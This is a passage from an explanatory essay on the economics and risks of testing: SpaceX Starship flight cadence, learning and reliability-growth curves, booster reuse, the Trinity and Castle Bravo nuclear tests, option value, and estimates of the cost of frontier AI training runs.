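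Nobody outside SpaceX can calculate its avoidable cost, but by the square-root rule, fifteen flights are the best number if that cost is 15², or 225, times the price of a flight. Building one vehicle costs an estimated $90 million, which would put the avoidable cost at about $20 billion, more than SpaceX had spent on the whole programme by May 2026. If each flight also delays the programme by a month, the price of a flight is about $300 million and the avoidable cost would have to be near $68 billion. The lower figure is believable for a rocket on which SpaceX has staked its satellite business, but the higher one is harder to defend. The exact figure also matters less than it seems. If the avoidable cost were only $5 billion and each flight cost $90 million, seven flights would be best, and fifteen would cost about 25% more in total.

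### Were the 2025 failures too close together?

The strongest criticism of the pace came in June 2025, two days after the explosion on the test stand. In *SpaceX’s Starship explosions reveal the high-cost of ‘fail fast’ R&D*, Buntz (2025) counted four major losses that year, each with a different root cause. The seventh flight had vibration and leaks. On the eighth, propellants mixed and ignited where they should not have. On the ninth, leaks left the vehicle unable to control which way it pointed. The explosion on the stand came from a nitrogen tank that burst below the pressure it had been built to withstand, according to Elon Musk.

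Buntz argued that "failing fast only works when you learn faster than you introduce new problems", and that SpaceX was probably testing faster than it could understand its failures. He contrasted Starship with NASA's Saturn V, which he credited with 13 successful launches in a row after methodical ground testing, and compared Starship to the Soviet N1, which failed four times for four different reasons. The Saturn V's record was slightly worse than he described, since two engines shut down early during its second flight, which had no crew, but NASA reached the Moon without losing a Saturn V.

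SpaceX's defenders can reply that successive failures should have different causes if the repairs work, because a vehicle with one fault fixed flies on until another fault stops it. If the eighth flight had failed because of the same vibration as the seventh, that would have been much stronger evidence that SpaceX was not learning.

A design so full of faults that each repair hardly matters would also be expected to fail from different causes. To tell whether the repairs are helping, one has to check whether later vehicles get further. In 2023 and 2024 they did, so the defence holds for those flights. The first flight failed before the stages separated, the second soon after, and the third during re-entry, while the fourth brought both stages down under control.

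It is weaker for 2025. SpaceX introduced a new version of the upper stage on the seventh flight, and the seventh and eighth flights failed during the same burn. The ninth got through that burn but then lost control, and the tenth was the first to do everything planned for the seventh. So SpaceX did work through its faults over four flights, but the eighth barely got past the point where the seventh failed.

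The causes were also more closely related than Buntz's count suggests. All four involved the systems that store or carry propellants and pressurised gas, and leaks were part of at least two. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* reports that SpaceX redesigned the upper stage's propulsion system for the third version, partly because of fires on flights of the second. If the plumbing as a whole was weak, repairing only the leak that had just destroyed a vehicle was not enough. This strengthens the case against the pace, because a longer review after the seventh flight would have had a fair chance of finding the general weakness.

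How long the review should have been depends on the cost of losing a vehicle. Suppose a loss sets the programme back a month, which costs about $300 million by the earlier estimate, while two more weeks of investigation cost about $100 million. The extra investigation is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the next vehicle by at least 33 percentage points, say from 60% to 27%. After one failure, a manager could reasonably doubt that two weeks would achieve so much, but after two failures during the same burn, she should have been more willing to believe it. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the team also learns from a lost vehicle.

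The third version is a partial test of the alternative, because SpaceX spent seven months on it between flights. New faults still appeared on the twelfth flight, when one of the booster's 33 engines shut down during the climb, several more failed as the booster tried to turn back, and the upper stage lost one of its six engines. The Space Review judged that SpaceX might need at least one more suborbital flight before trying for orbit, and SpaceX did make one. But none of the third version's four upper stages failed before it could return, whereas the first three of the second version all did.

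The boosters improved less steadily. On the twelfth flight, the booster failed while turning back towards the launch site. On the thirteenth, the booster completed the turn but lost engines during its landing burn, and on the fourteenth, the booster splashed down under control. On the fifteenth, the booster again cut its turn short, after the low-fuel signal that SpaceX had not yet explained.

SpaceX had not announced a date for the sixteenth flight when Xataka's *Una red de control aéreo, un aviso a navegantes* reported that airspace restrictions and a coastguard notice pointed to 16 December. That would be 33 days after the fifteenth flight, the shortest gap so far, and neither stage had yet had its engines fired on the ground. If SpaceX launches that soon without finding the cause of the low-fuel signal, the sixteenth booster will fly as a parallel test with the fifteenth, and may attempt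 its return with the same fault.

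## Counting what repeated manufacture and reuse teach

The square-root rule assumes a fixed price per test, but a factory's eighth rocket rarely costs the same as its first. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of this effect in 1936. According to Ahern and Ritschel (2025), he found that the cumulative average cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the number built doubled. Engineers now call this relation the learning curve.

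Suppose the fall is 20% per doubling. In the version that is easiest to use, the rule applies to the cost of each unit:

*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) / *n*^0.32,

where *C*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th unit, and the exponent 0.32 is the one that makes the cost fall by a fifth when *n* doubles. If the first vehicle costs $100 million, the second costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million and the eighth $51.2 million.

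Wright's own rule was about the average cost of all the units so far, and that gives quite different prices for the same 20%:

| Vehicle | Its cost if the rule applies to each unit ($ million) | Its cost if the rule applies to the average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 64 | 45 |
| 8 | 51 | 35 |
| All eight together | 535 | 410 |

A manager who hears that a supplier is on "an 80% curve" should ask which version the supplier means, because the difference comes to $125 million over eight vehicles.

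She should also ask which costs the curve covers. Wright's hypothesis concerned labour, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Workers get faster with practice, but the hundredth rocket needs as much metal as the first, so the total cost probably falls more slowly than the labour cost. The line may not stay straight, either. *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (Asher, 1956) examined whether it described unit costs accurately.

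The reason the cost falls is less clear. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright offered three explanations and was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people have often treated the relation as causal and used it to set policy. But costs may also fall because machine tools improve over time, or a company may build more of something because it has become cheaper. A team that doubles its output of prototypes to lower the cost will be disappointed if the fall came mostly from better tools.

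### Cheaper articles and more tests

In the earlier example, with an avoidable cost of 900 and a fixed price of 25 per test, the best number of tests was six, for a total of 300. If 25 is only the price of the first article and each doubling of the number built cuts the unit price by a fifth, the best number rises to nine and the total drops to 246. Six tests would already bring the total down to 257, so most of the saving doesn't depend on running more tests.

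The effect is larger if the company goes on to build the same vehicle for sale. If it plans to build 100 vehicles in all, adding a test vehicle raises the total cost by only the cost of the 101st, about $23 million, even if the test vehicle itself costs $51 million to build. The company recovers the difference because every later vehicle is one step further down the learning curve. This depends on the cost falling because the factory builds more, and on the test vehicle being nearly the same as the ones for sale.

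Cheaper manufacture barely lowers the cost of a test when most of that cost comes from delay. By the earlier estimate, one more Starship flight that holds up the programme for a month costs about $303 million, of which the vehicle is $90 million. If the vehicle's cost fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, three more doublings would bring it down to $46 million, but the whole flight would become only about a seventh cheaper.

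Small, numerous parts get cheaper with repeated manufacture much sooner than large ones. A complete Starship has 39 engines, so if cost falls 20% with each doubling of the number built, the last engine on the first vehicle would cost 31% as much as the first. A rocket with one huge engine would need 39 flights to reach the same reduction.

Changing the design loses some of these savings. Suppose the team has built eight vehicles and then changes the parts that make up 40% of the work. The unchanged 60% continues down the learning curve, but the new parts start again at first-unit cost. The ninth vehicle then costs about $70 million, roughly what the third one cost, instead of $49 million.

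### Reliability growth

Repeated testing also makes the machine fail less often. In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane studied development tests of aircraft accessories. At each failure, he divided the total test time so far by the number of failures so far. When he plotted these averages against test time on logarithmic scales, the points tended to lie on a straight line, which means that the average time between failures grows as a power of test time:

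time between failures = *k* × *T*^*g*.

*T* is the total test time, *k* is a constant that depends on the machine, and *g* is the growth exponent, the slope of Duane's line. With *g* = 0.4, ten times as much testing multiplies the interval by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

*Duane plots*, a section of the engineering handbook from NIST, the American standards agency, works through a 1,500-hour test with eight failures. The first three came within 145 hours and the last three took 944. The fitted exponent, *g*, is 0.437. Dividing 1,500 hours by eight gives an average of 187.5 hours between failures, but that includes early failures whose causes the engineers have since removed. To estimate the average time between failures at the end of the test, NIST divides 187.5 by 1 − *g*, which gives 333 hours.

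At the same exponent, doubling that to 667 hours would take about 7,300 hours of testing in total, nearly five times what the team had done. The engineers find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to appear and repairing it helps less.

How well the team works makes a great difference. NIST gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the range for virtually all such tests. The low end is typical of an inexperienced team or a machine with many poorly understood failures, and the high end is close to the best anyone achieves.

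| Growth exponent | Interval after ten times the testing | Testing needed for ten times the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times as long | about 2,150 times as much |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times as long | about 316 times as much |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as long | about 46 times as much |

A team at 0.3 that wants a much more reliable machine will usually gain more by improving how it investigates failures than by buying test hours.

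In 1974 Larry Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model, now known as the Crow-AMSAA model after the US Army office that spread its use. Failures arrive at random, at a rate that falls as a power of test time:

failure rate = *μβT*^(*β* − 1).

Here *μ* sets the scale and *β* equals 1 − *g*, so a growth exponent of 0.4 means *β* = 0.6. If *β* is 1 the machine isn't improving, and if it is above 1 the machine is getting worse. Because the model gives a probability for any pattern of failures, engineers can use it to plan how many test hours they need or to check whether a programme is on course. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of these methods for the Pentagon, describes the model as the industry standard in defence but doubts one of its features. In the model, reliability rises smoothly during a test even while nobody is changing the machine, whereas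 real reliability rises in steps, when engineers install repairs.

### What the growth depends on

If engineers record failures but return the machine to the test stand unchanged, failures keep coming at the same rate and *g* is zero, however long they test. Dwyer writes that engineers would ideally correct each failure as they discover it, but that field data do not usually fit this ideal. A rocket company that launches its next vehicle before the repair for the last failure is ready adds a flight to *T* without the growth that the formula predicts for it.

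Repairs also work only in part, and engineers skip some of them because of cost. A second kind of model, which the Pentagon has used more recently, includes both effects. Suppose a machine fails ten times per 1,000 hours. The team is willing to repair the faults that cause eight of those failures, and each repair prevents three quarters of the failures from its fault. Two failures remain from the repaired faults and two from the faults left alone, so the average time between failures rises from 100 hours to 250. Even perfect repairs would raise it only to 500 hours, because the unrepaired faults would still cause two failures.

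Reliability growth in one setting may not carry over to another. The National Research Council panel gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat. It may fail more often in the heat even though it has fewer faults. Planners sometimes allow for this with a margin. In one planning curve that the panel reproduces, the team aims for 90 hours between failures by the end of development testing so that it can expect 81 in the first operational test.

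A new design partly resets this curve too. New parts bring new faults, as they did on Starship's second version, but the later vehicles kept much of what SpaceX had learned from earlier ones. A single curve fitted through all fifteen flights would mix three designs, and five or so flights of each are far too few to estimate an exponent.

### Flying the same booster again

Reuse lowers the cost of a flight by spreading the cost of building a vehicle over many flights. If a booster costs 40 to build and the crew spends a fixed amount on it between flights, the cost per flight is:

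| Flights per booster | With 2 spent between flights | With 20 spent between flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 22 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 20.5 |

Most of the saving comes from the first ten flights. After that, the cost per flight depends mainly on the work done between flights. The Space Shuttle, which needed long overhauls, fits the right-hand column.

Falcon 9 appears to be in the left-hand column. SpaceX reported in its 2026 filing that it had made about 650 orbital launches by 31 March, more than 540 of them with a reused booster. It had reflown one first stage 34 times. Its fleet had 24 boosters, each qualified for 40 launches, and it said they needed only "minimal refurbishment" between missions. The refurbishment claim comes from a company selling its shares, but launching so often with so few boosters would be hard if the work between flights took months.

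Reuse also slows the factory's learning, because the factory builds fewer units. Only about 110 of those launches flew without a used booster. Falcon 9 still discards its second stage on every flight, as The Insider notes, so SpaceX has built more than 620 second stages. If it had also discarded every booster, the 620th booster would have cost about 43% less than the 110th on a 20% learning curve. But each booster has flown about six times on average, which cuts the building cost per flight by more than 80%, so reuse is still much cheaper. Its advantage would be smaller for a vehicle that is cheap to build and expensive to inspect.

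Recovery also gives engineers used hardware to inspect. When a rocket falls into the sea, they have the readings it sent by radio and perhaps some wreckage. If it lands, they can take it apart, and they may find a turbine blade cracked halfway through or a seal burned down to its last millimetre, even though every reading was normal. Without the hardware, they would count that flight as a success and not learn of the damage. Recovery therefore makes successful flights much more informative, which matters most late in a programme, when failures are rare.

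Some faults appear only after repeated use. If a crack grows by a tenth of a millimetre on each flight and the part breaks at two millimetres, a rocket that flies once will never fail from it, but a reusable one will break on its twentieth flight. A company can find such faults before they affect the rest of its fleet by flying one booster many more times than the others and inspecting it closely. It can also put its own satellites on that booster rather than a customer's.

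Cheap flights also build up evidence of reliability. A team needs about 300 flights without a failure to be 95% sure that its rocket fails less than once in a hundred flights, and few companies could afford to build 300 boosters for that. SpaceX puts the success rate of its Falcon rockets at over 99%, which it could only have shown with a long record. It also says that more flights speed up improvements in design, manufacturing and operations. This is plausible, but the company doesn't say how much of the improvement came from recovered boosters.

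Starship has a much shorter record. The Insider reports that by November 2026 SpaceX had caught three boosters and reflown one of them, which it caught in January 2025 and flew again that May. After the tower caught the upper stage from the fifteenth flight, engineers began inspecting it, but no upper stage has flown twice. Even one intact vehicle is a large step for the heat shield, because engineers can now examine tiles that have been through re-entry from orbit instead of judging them from cameras and sensors.

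During development, a team may learn more from a returned vehicle by cutting it up than by flying it again. The design changes quickly, so by the time the crew has prepared an old vehicle, another flight may test parts that the team has already replaced in newer vehicles. Reflying it still makes sense if the team wants to test reuse itself, or needs a booster to launch a new upper stage and the booster's version doesn't matter much.

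### Building the factory before the rocket works

To get far down the learning curve, a company needs a factory, and it has to decide when to build one. Hans Koenigsmann, SpaceX's former vice president of flight reliability, told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard that building early is risky because each change to the rocket then forces a change to the factory. SpaceX took that risk with Starship by building a plant in Texas meant to produce rockets at roughly the pace of airliners.

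SpaceX's rules seem consistent with his view. The company's method, "The Algorithm", has five steps: question the requirements, delete parts and processes, optimise what is left, speed up the cycle, and finally automate, but only the processes that have proved to work. Automation comes last because money spent on a robot to weld a bracket is wasted if the bracket is later deleted.

There is still a good case for building the factory early, and it depends mainly on how often the team flies. Suppose a company will eventually need a $500 million factory that cuts the cost of a vehicle from $100 million to $40 million, and is deciding whether to build it a year early. If it flies five test vehicles that year, the factory saves $300 million. Spending the $500 million a year sooner costs $50 million at 10% interest, and a 20% chance of abandoning the design during the year adds an expected loss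 of $100 million. Building early therefore saves money if working the year's design changes into the factory costs less than the remaining $150 million, or $30 million per vehicle. If the company flew only two vehicles that year, the factory would save $120 million, which wouldn't cover the $150 million for interest and risk even if the design never changed.

The sum leaves out two other reasons to build early. First, vehicles from the real factory are better test articles because they include its manufacturing defects. If Boeing was right that manufacturing caused the 787's wing to separate at the join, a carefully hand-built airframe might have passed. Second, engineers can find the factory's own faults only by running it. A company that waits for a settled design before looking for those faults will have a working rocket that it can't build in quantity.

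The cost of each change depends partly on what the company puts in the factory. Buildings, cranes and welding stands are useful for almost any version of the rocket, and a metal printer can make a new shape from a new file, but a mould or a dedicated assembly line fits only one design. Making parts in-house also helps, because the company can change its own process without renegotiating a contract. SpaceX says it makes about 80% of Starship itself, and that this lets it finish cycles in weeks that take some older companies years. A team that expects many more changes can therefore build the general-purpose part of the factory early and add moulds and robots once test flights have stopped changing the parts they would make.

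## Checking that a failed test can be contained and understood

The cost comparisons so far assume that a failed test destroys little beyond the test article and teaches the engineers what to change. Before comparing costs, a manager should check that any damage will be contained, that the engineers can detect a failure and find its cause, and that the test article behaves as the real product will. If any of these conditions isn't met, she can often change the test instead of giving it up.

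### The four checks

The possible damage from a failed test is unacceptable if it could harm people who have not agreed to the risk, or cost more than the company can pay. It is a warning sign if planners can give a probability for the worst case but no physical limit on it. A tank holding ten tonnes of propellant can release only the energy in those ten tonnes, but nobody can set a similar limit on a fire that might spread to a town. Engineers can reduce the possible damage by testing a smaller version, testing one component with only the fuel it needs, or moving to an empty site. A tank with every dimension cut to a tenth holds a thousandth of the propellant, though small models mislead in the ways described earlier.

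A failure can also go unnoticed. One sign is a reassuring result that the instruments would have given even if the part had failed, such as a smooth pressure reading from a sensor too slow to catch a spike. Another is quantities that don't add up, such as a tenth of the coolant missing after a run. Engineers can check their instruments by planting a known fault, such as a cracked weld, and seeing whether the readings reveal it. If they don't, the engineers can test the part on a bench, where they can fit more sensors and cut it open afterwards. In the worked example, a prototype whose instruments registered only 60% of flaws would save 28, less than its price of 40.

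Sometimes a test clearly fails but the team can't tell why, because two or three causes fit the data and each calls for a different repair. If the prototype in the example exposed a flaw without showing which part to change, the team would have to redesign for 120 instead of repairing for 50, and the prototype's net value would fall from 51 to about 24. This happens most easily when teams change many things at once. They can make the cause easier to find by changing fewer things, keeping an identical spare to test again, or testing the suspect parts alone. They can also list the most likely failures before the test and, for each pair, choose a measurement that would distinguish the two.

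Engineers can tell that a test article behaves differently from the product when the product fails in service in ways no test produced, or when their predictions miss in the same direction whenever conditions change. The usual remedy is to widen the test conditions in stages and compare prediction with measurement at each stage, because, as the heat-flow example showed, a test reveals little about conditions far from its own. Test pilots do this when they fly a new aircraft slightly faster on each flight. If the next step is too dangerous, the team can do more analysis and limit the product to the conditions it has already tested.

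### A small chance of a very large loss

Poor instruments reduce a test's value, and damage that isn't contained can make that value strongly negative. Suppose the prototype in the worked example carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million, which lowers the prototype's net value from $51 million to −$49 million. The analysis carries no such risk, so it is still worth $18 million.

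| Chance that the test causes the accident | Average loss | Net value of the prototype | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 50 | Prototype |
| 0.1% | 10 | 41 | Prototype |
| 0.33% | 33 | 18 | Equal |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1 | Analysis |
| 1% | 100 | −49 | Analysis |

Two engineers can disagree widely about the chance of a flaw and still agree to build the prototype. But if one puts the chance of the accident at 0.1% and the other at 1%, they will disagree about whether to build it, because building is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.33%. They can't resolve this by testing. To be 95% sure that the chance is below 0.33%, they would have to run about 900 prototypes without an accident, at a cost of $36 billion. If the true chance were 0.33%, they would have a 95% chance of causing the accident during those runs.

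They can do better by breaking the accident into steps. Suppose it happens only if a tank bursts, which bench tests put at 5%, and a blast wall then fails, which tests on the wall put at 2%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, but that assumes the burst doesn't weaken the wall. If the wall fails half the time when this tank bursts, the chance of an accident is 2.5%, and separate tests of the tank and the wall would not show that the burst makes the wall more likely to fail.

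An estimate like this is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance of the disaster if the calculation is sound. The full figure has two parts:

chance of disaster = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but the argument behind it has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster would be 10% if it did. The risk from a mistaken argument is then 0.1%, which is a thousand times the calculated figure and almost all of the total risk.

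Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for that disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so a decision-maker can conclude from the number only that the risk is small if the physics is right. The real risk may still be small, because a flawed safety argument seldom means that the thing is dangerous, and the 10% above is much too high for most scare stories. The manager still has to estimate the second part, which she can't calculate.

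### Trinity

On 16 July 1945, American scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. During the war, some of them had asked whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. A test could show that this did not happen, but if it did, nobody would survive to learn from it. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists had ruled it out before the test, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it.

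In 1946, the year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, so it may differ in places from the wartime reasoning. The reaction can spread only if each new region of air gains more energy than it loses. Fusing nuclei heat the air around them, but much of that energy passes to electrons, which radiate it away, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the gain with the loss over a range of temperatures.

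When they did not know a number, they used the most dangerous value they could defend. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide, even at energies where electrical repulsion would normally keep them apart. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most of any relevant reaction, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. They also considered hydrogen in clouds of steam over a heated ocean. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature.

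The margin shrank as the air got hotter and was smallest near 10 million electronvolts, or about 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light before it could escape, which would stop the reaction.

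The argument is strong because its errors are all in the same direction and it doesn't rely on a single barrier. Even so, the three physicists ended the Los Alamos National Laboratory report by cautioning that some less simple way of burning remained a distant possibility, that the argument was complex, and that it lacked satisfactory experimental support. Researchers could safely gather some of that support by measuring in a laboratory how often nitrogen nuclei react. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, did a fuller calculation and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

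### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States fired a hydrogen device called Bravo, the first of the Castle series, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the designers' prediction as five to six megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but the explosion released 15 megatons. Only 40% of the lithium in the fusion fuel was lithium-6, the isotope the designers were relying on. They had treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert, but fast neutrons split it too and produced extra fuel. Their calculation left out this reaction, so more precise inputs would not have corrected the prediction.

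Within hours, radioactive debris was falling on inhabited atolls, some more than 100 miles away, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) call this test the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. Theirs is an official history from the Los Alamos laboratory and a Pentagon agency, so they had some reason to defend the people who ran the test, but they document it closely.

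Kunkle and Ristvet reject the usual explanation that Castle Bravo's unexpected yield caused the harm. The designers had calculated an upper limit as well as a likely yield, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within that limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, set aircraft distances and other protection for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the smaller explosion would have produced a cloud of similar height and shape. The cloud from Union, a seven-megaton shot later in the series, reached 94,000 feet.

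The forecast of where the debris would fall was wrong. The planners thought most of it would rise into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and that whatever came down would take more than 12 hours to fall and be too weak and scattered to matter. Their main evidence was Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. The planners took this as a sign that the rest had stayed aloft. But nobody had yet measured fallout on the open sea, so they could not tell whether the missing debris had stayed up or had fallen there undetected.

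The Bravo planners knew their data were thin and added safety margins. They planned for 12 hours of fallout instead of six, allowed for smaller particles, which doubled the area they kept clear, and widened the sector downwind. These margins did not protect the islanders because they adjusted the inputs to a model that was wrong about the stratosphere. Other scientists had scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton test in Nevada, a 14,000th of Bravo's yield, and also predicted that the inhabited atolls would be well outside the danger area. The planners had little confidence in this forecast because dry desert soil is very different from wet coral.

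The wish to understand the device also made the damage harder to contain. Firing it on a barge in the lagoon would have thrown up less solid debris, and dropping it from an aircraft would have reduced the fallout far more. But to learn exactly how the device worked, the scientists ran long vacuum pipes from it to an instrument bunker on land. The planners rejected air drops as unsound for a series whose main purpose was information. They also doubted that the aircraft could carry the devices safely.

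Two months after Bravo, before a 13.5-megaton shot called Yankee, scientists hurriedly arranged to sample the sea east of Bikini, which let them map the fallout. They could have done a similar survey after Mike, when the debris was unaccounted for, as a cheap way to check the stratosphere theory before Bravo.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The islanders could not undo their exposure, and waiting can be worth more when a loss is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for decisions about developing natural land. Someone who wants to flood a wild valley for a reservoir can wait a year, but cannot make the valley wild again after flooding it. Flooding it now therefore gives up the chance to use anything people might learn in the meantime about what the valley is worth.

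Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as

option value = E[max(*L*, *D*)] − max(E[*L*], E[*D*]),

where *L* is the future benefit of leaving the land alone, *D* is the future benefit of developing it, and E is an expected value. In the first term the owner learns the benefits and then chooses, and in the second she has to choose on averages. This is the value-of-information formula from earlier, with benefits in place of costs, and like that value it can't be negative. The difference is that the information is worth something only to an owner who has not yet acted.

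The same reasoning applies to the risky prototype. Suppose its 1% chance of an accident comes from a 10% chance that the design is dangerous, in which case a test causes the accident one time in ten. If the team must decide now, it chooses the analysis, which is worth 18. If a study could first establish whether the design is dangerous, the team would build the prototype in the 90% of cases where it is safe, which is worth 51, and otherwise use the analysis, which is still worth 18. The average is 47.7, so being able to wait is worth about 30. If each month of delay reduces that value by 10, the team should wait for a study that takes less than three months, provided the study costs almost nothing.

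Waiting helps only if the team will learn something in the meantime, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The chapter's example is global warming, where postponing action avoids irrecoverable spending but lets the warming continue.

Sometimes people can learn something only by taking an irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this strengthens the case for acting, at least a little. For example, an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but it can start with a few exploratory wells. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right amount of development depends on how much the first small step reveals. They also think that people can usually study environmental harm without causing it. An engineer planning a dangerous test can likewise ask whether she can learn the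 answer another way and, if not, how small a test would provide it. Arrow and Fisher's argument still allows irreversible steps. The decision-maker reduces the estimated benefits to account for irreversibility, then compares them with the costs as usual.

### When fear of rare losses stops useful tests

A critic could reply that this reasoning would forbid almost any test, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh the benefits, however unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection under its usual name, "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by threatening an absurdly large harm.

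When the possible loss has a fixed size, a tiny chance of it is not enough reason to refuse a test. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion costs $10,000 on average, which is negligible next to a $40 million prototype. A manager who refused every test with any chance of such a loss would be choosing the analysis over the prototype for no good reason, at a cost of 33 per design. She might also be shifting the danger to customers, because a flaw that the test would have exposed can cause an accident when they are using the product. The objection to testing is strongest when the possible loss has no limit, as when physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A probability alone could not settle that question, so they looked for a reason why the reaction could not spread at all.

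A manager can't escape by refusing to state a probability either, as Hakansson argued. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on.

Engineers often deal with this by limiting the loss, which they can usually calculate much more accurately than the chance of an accident. They load only the fuel a test needs, clear people from the area, and fly over water with a system that destroys a stray rocket. Suppose such measures cost 15 and cut the worst loss in the example from $10 billion to $1 billion. The prototype is then worth 35 if the chance of an accident is 0.1% and 26 if it is 1%. It beats the analysis either way, so the two engineers no longer have to agree on the chance of an accident.

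The Castle planners limited some losses this way. Before and after each shot, they searched for ships and aircraft in a 30-degree sector reaching 500 miles downwind, and they would not fire if the sector included an inhabited island. The rule was sound, but they drew the sector from the same mistaken forecast. Their orders also forbade the first shot before 1 March, although they were ready earlier and the winds on 27 or 28 February would have been somewhat better. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, later wrote that he would rather have the shots ready early and fire when the weather suited.

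Graves and Ogle also cancelled the test of the device then planned for the Yankee shot, because Bravo's success had made it obsolete and they judged that what they could still learn from it did not justify the explosion. The device was already assembled on site and might have produced the largest American explosion ever. The preparations had cost vast sums, and taking the device apart and shipping it home would add to the expense. Later in the series they cancelled the test of another device after a related test had shown that it would not work.

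## Costing frontier AI training in the same terms

An AI developer can cost a training run in the same way a rocket company costs a flight. The weights correspond to the test article, and a data centre full of specialised chips to the test stand. The biggest difference is that a failed run leaves the data centre intact, and engineers can usually resume the run from a saved copy.

### The price of one run

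Developers seldom publish what a run cost, so most figures are outside estimates. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the number of arithmetic operations in a run into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip for an hour.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. A run of 10²⁵ operations is at the low end of the range that the research group Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, with 25% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour, that run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu's ranges of 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price put the cost between $12 million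 and $56 million. Reinforcement learning is harder to price because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. For that stage, Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of that period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low values for chips, days and the price of chip time gives $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. Each value has only about a one-in-ten chance of being that low or that high, so both totals are unlikely. The middle of the range is about $390 million, so $500 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a large run, though not a measured cost.

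The price of training doesn't rise with every generation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because market pressure left too little time to scale up the later training stages.

### Experiments and final runs

As with Starship, the average cost of a run depends on which spending is counted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Dividing the whole budget by the number of big models would make each one look about ten times as expensive as its final run.

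Denain and Wu checked whether this split was specific to OpenAI by examining the accounts of two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing ($ million) | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |
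| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |

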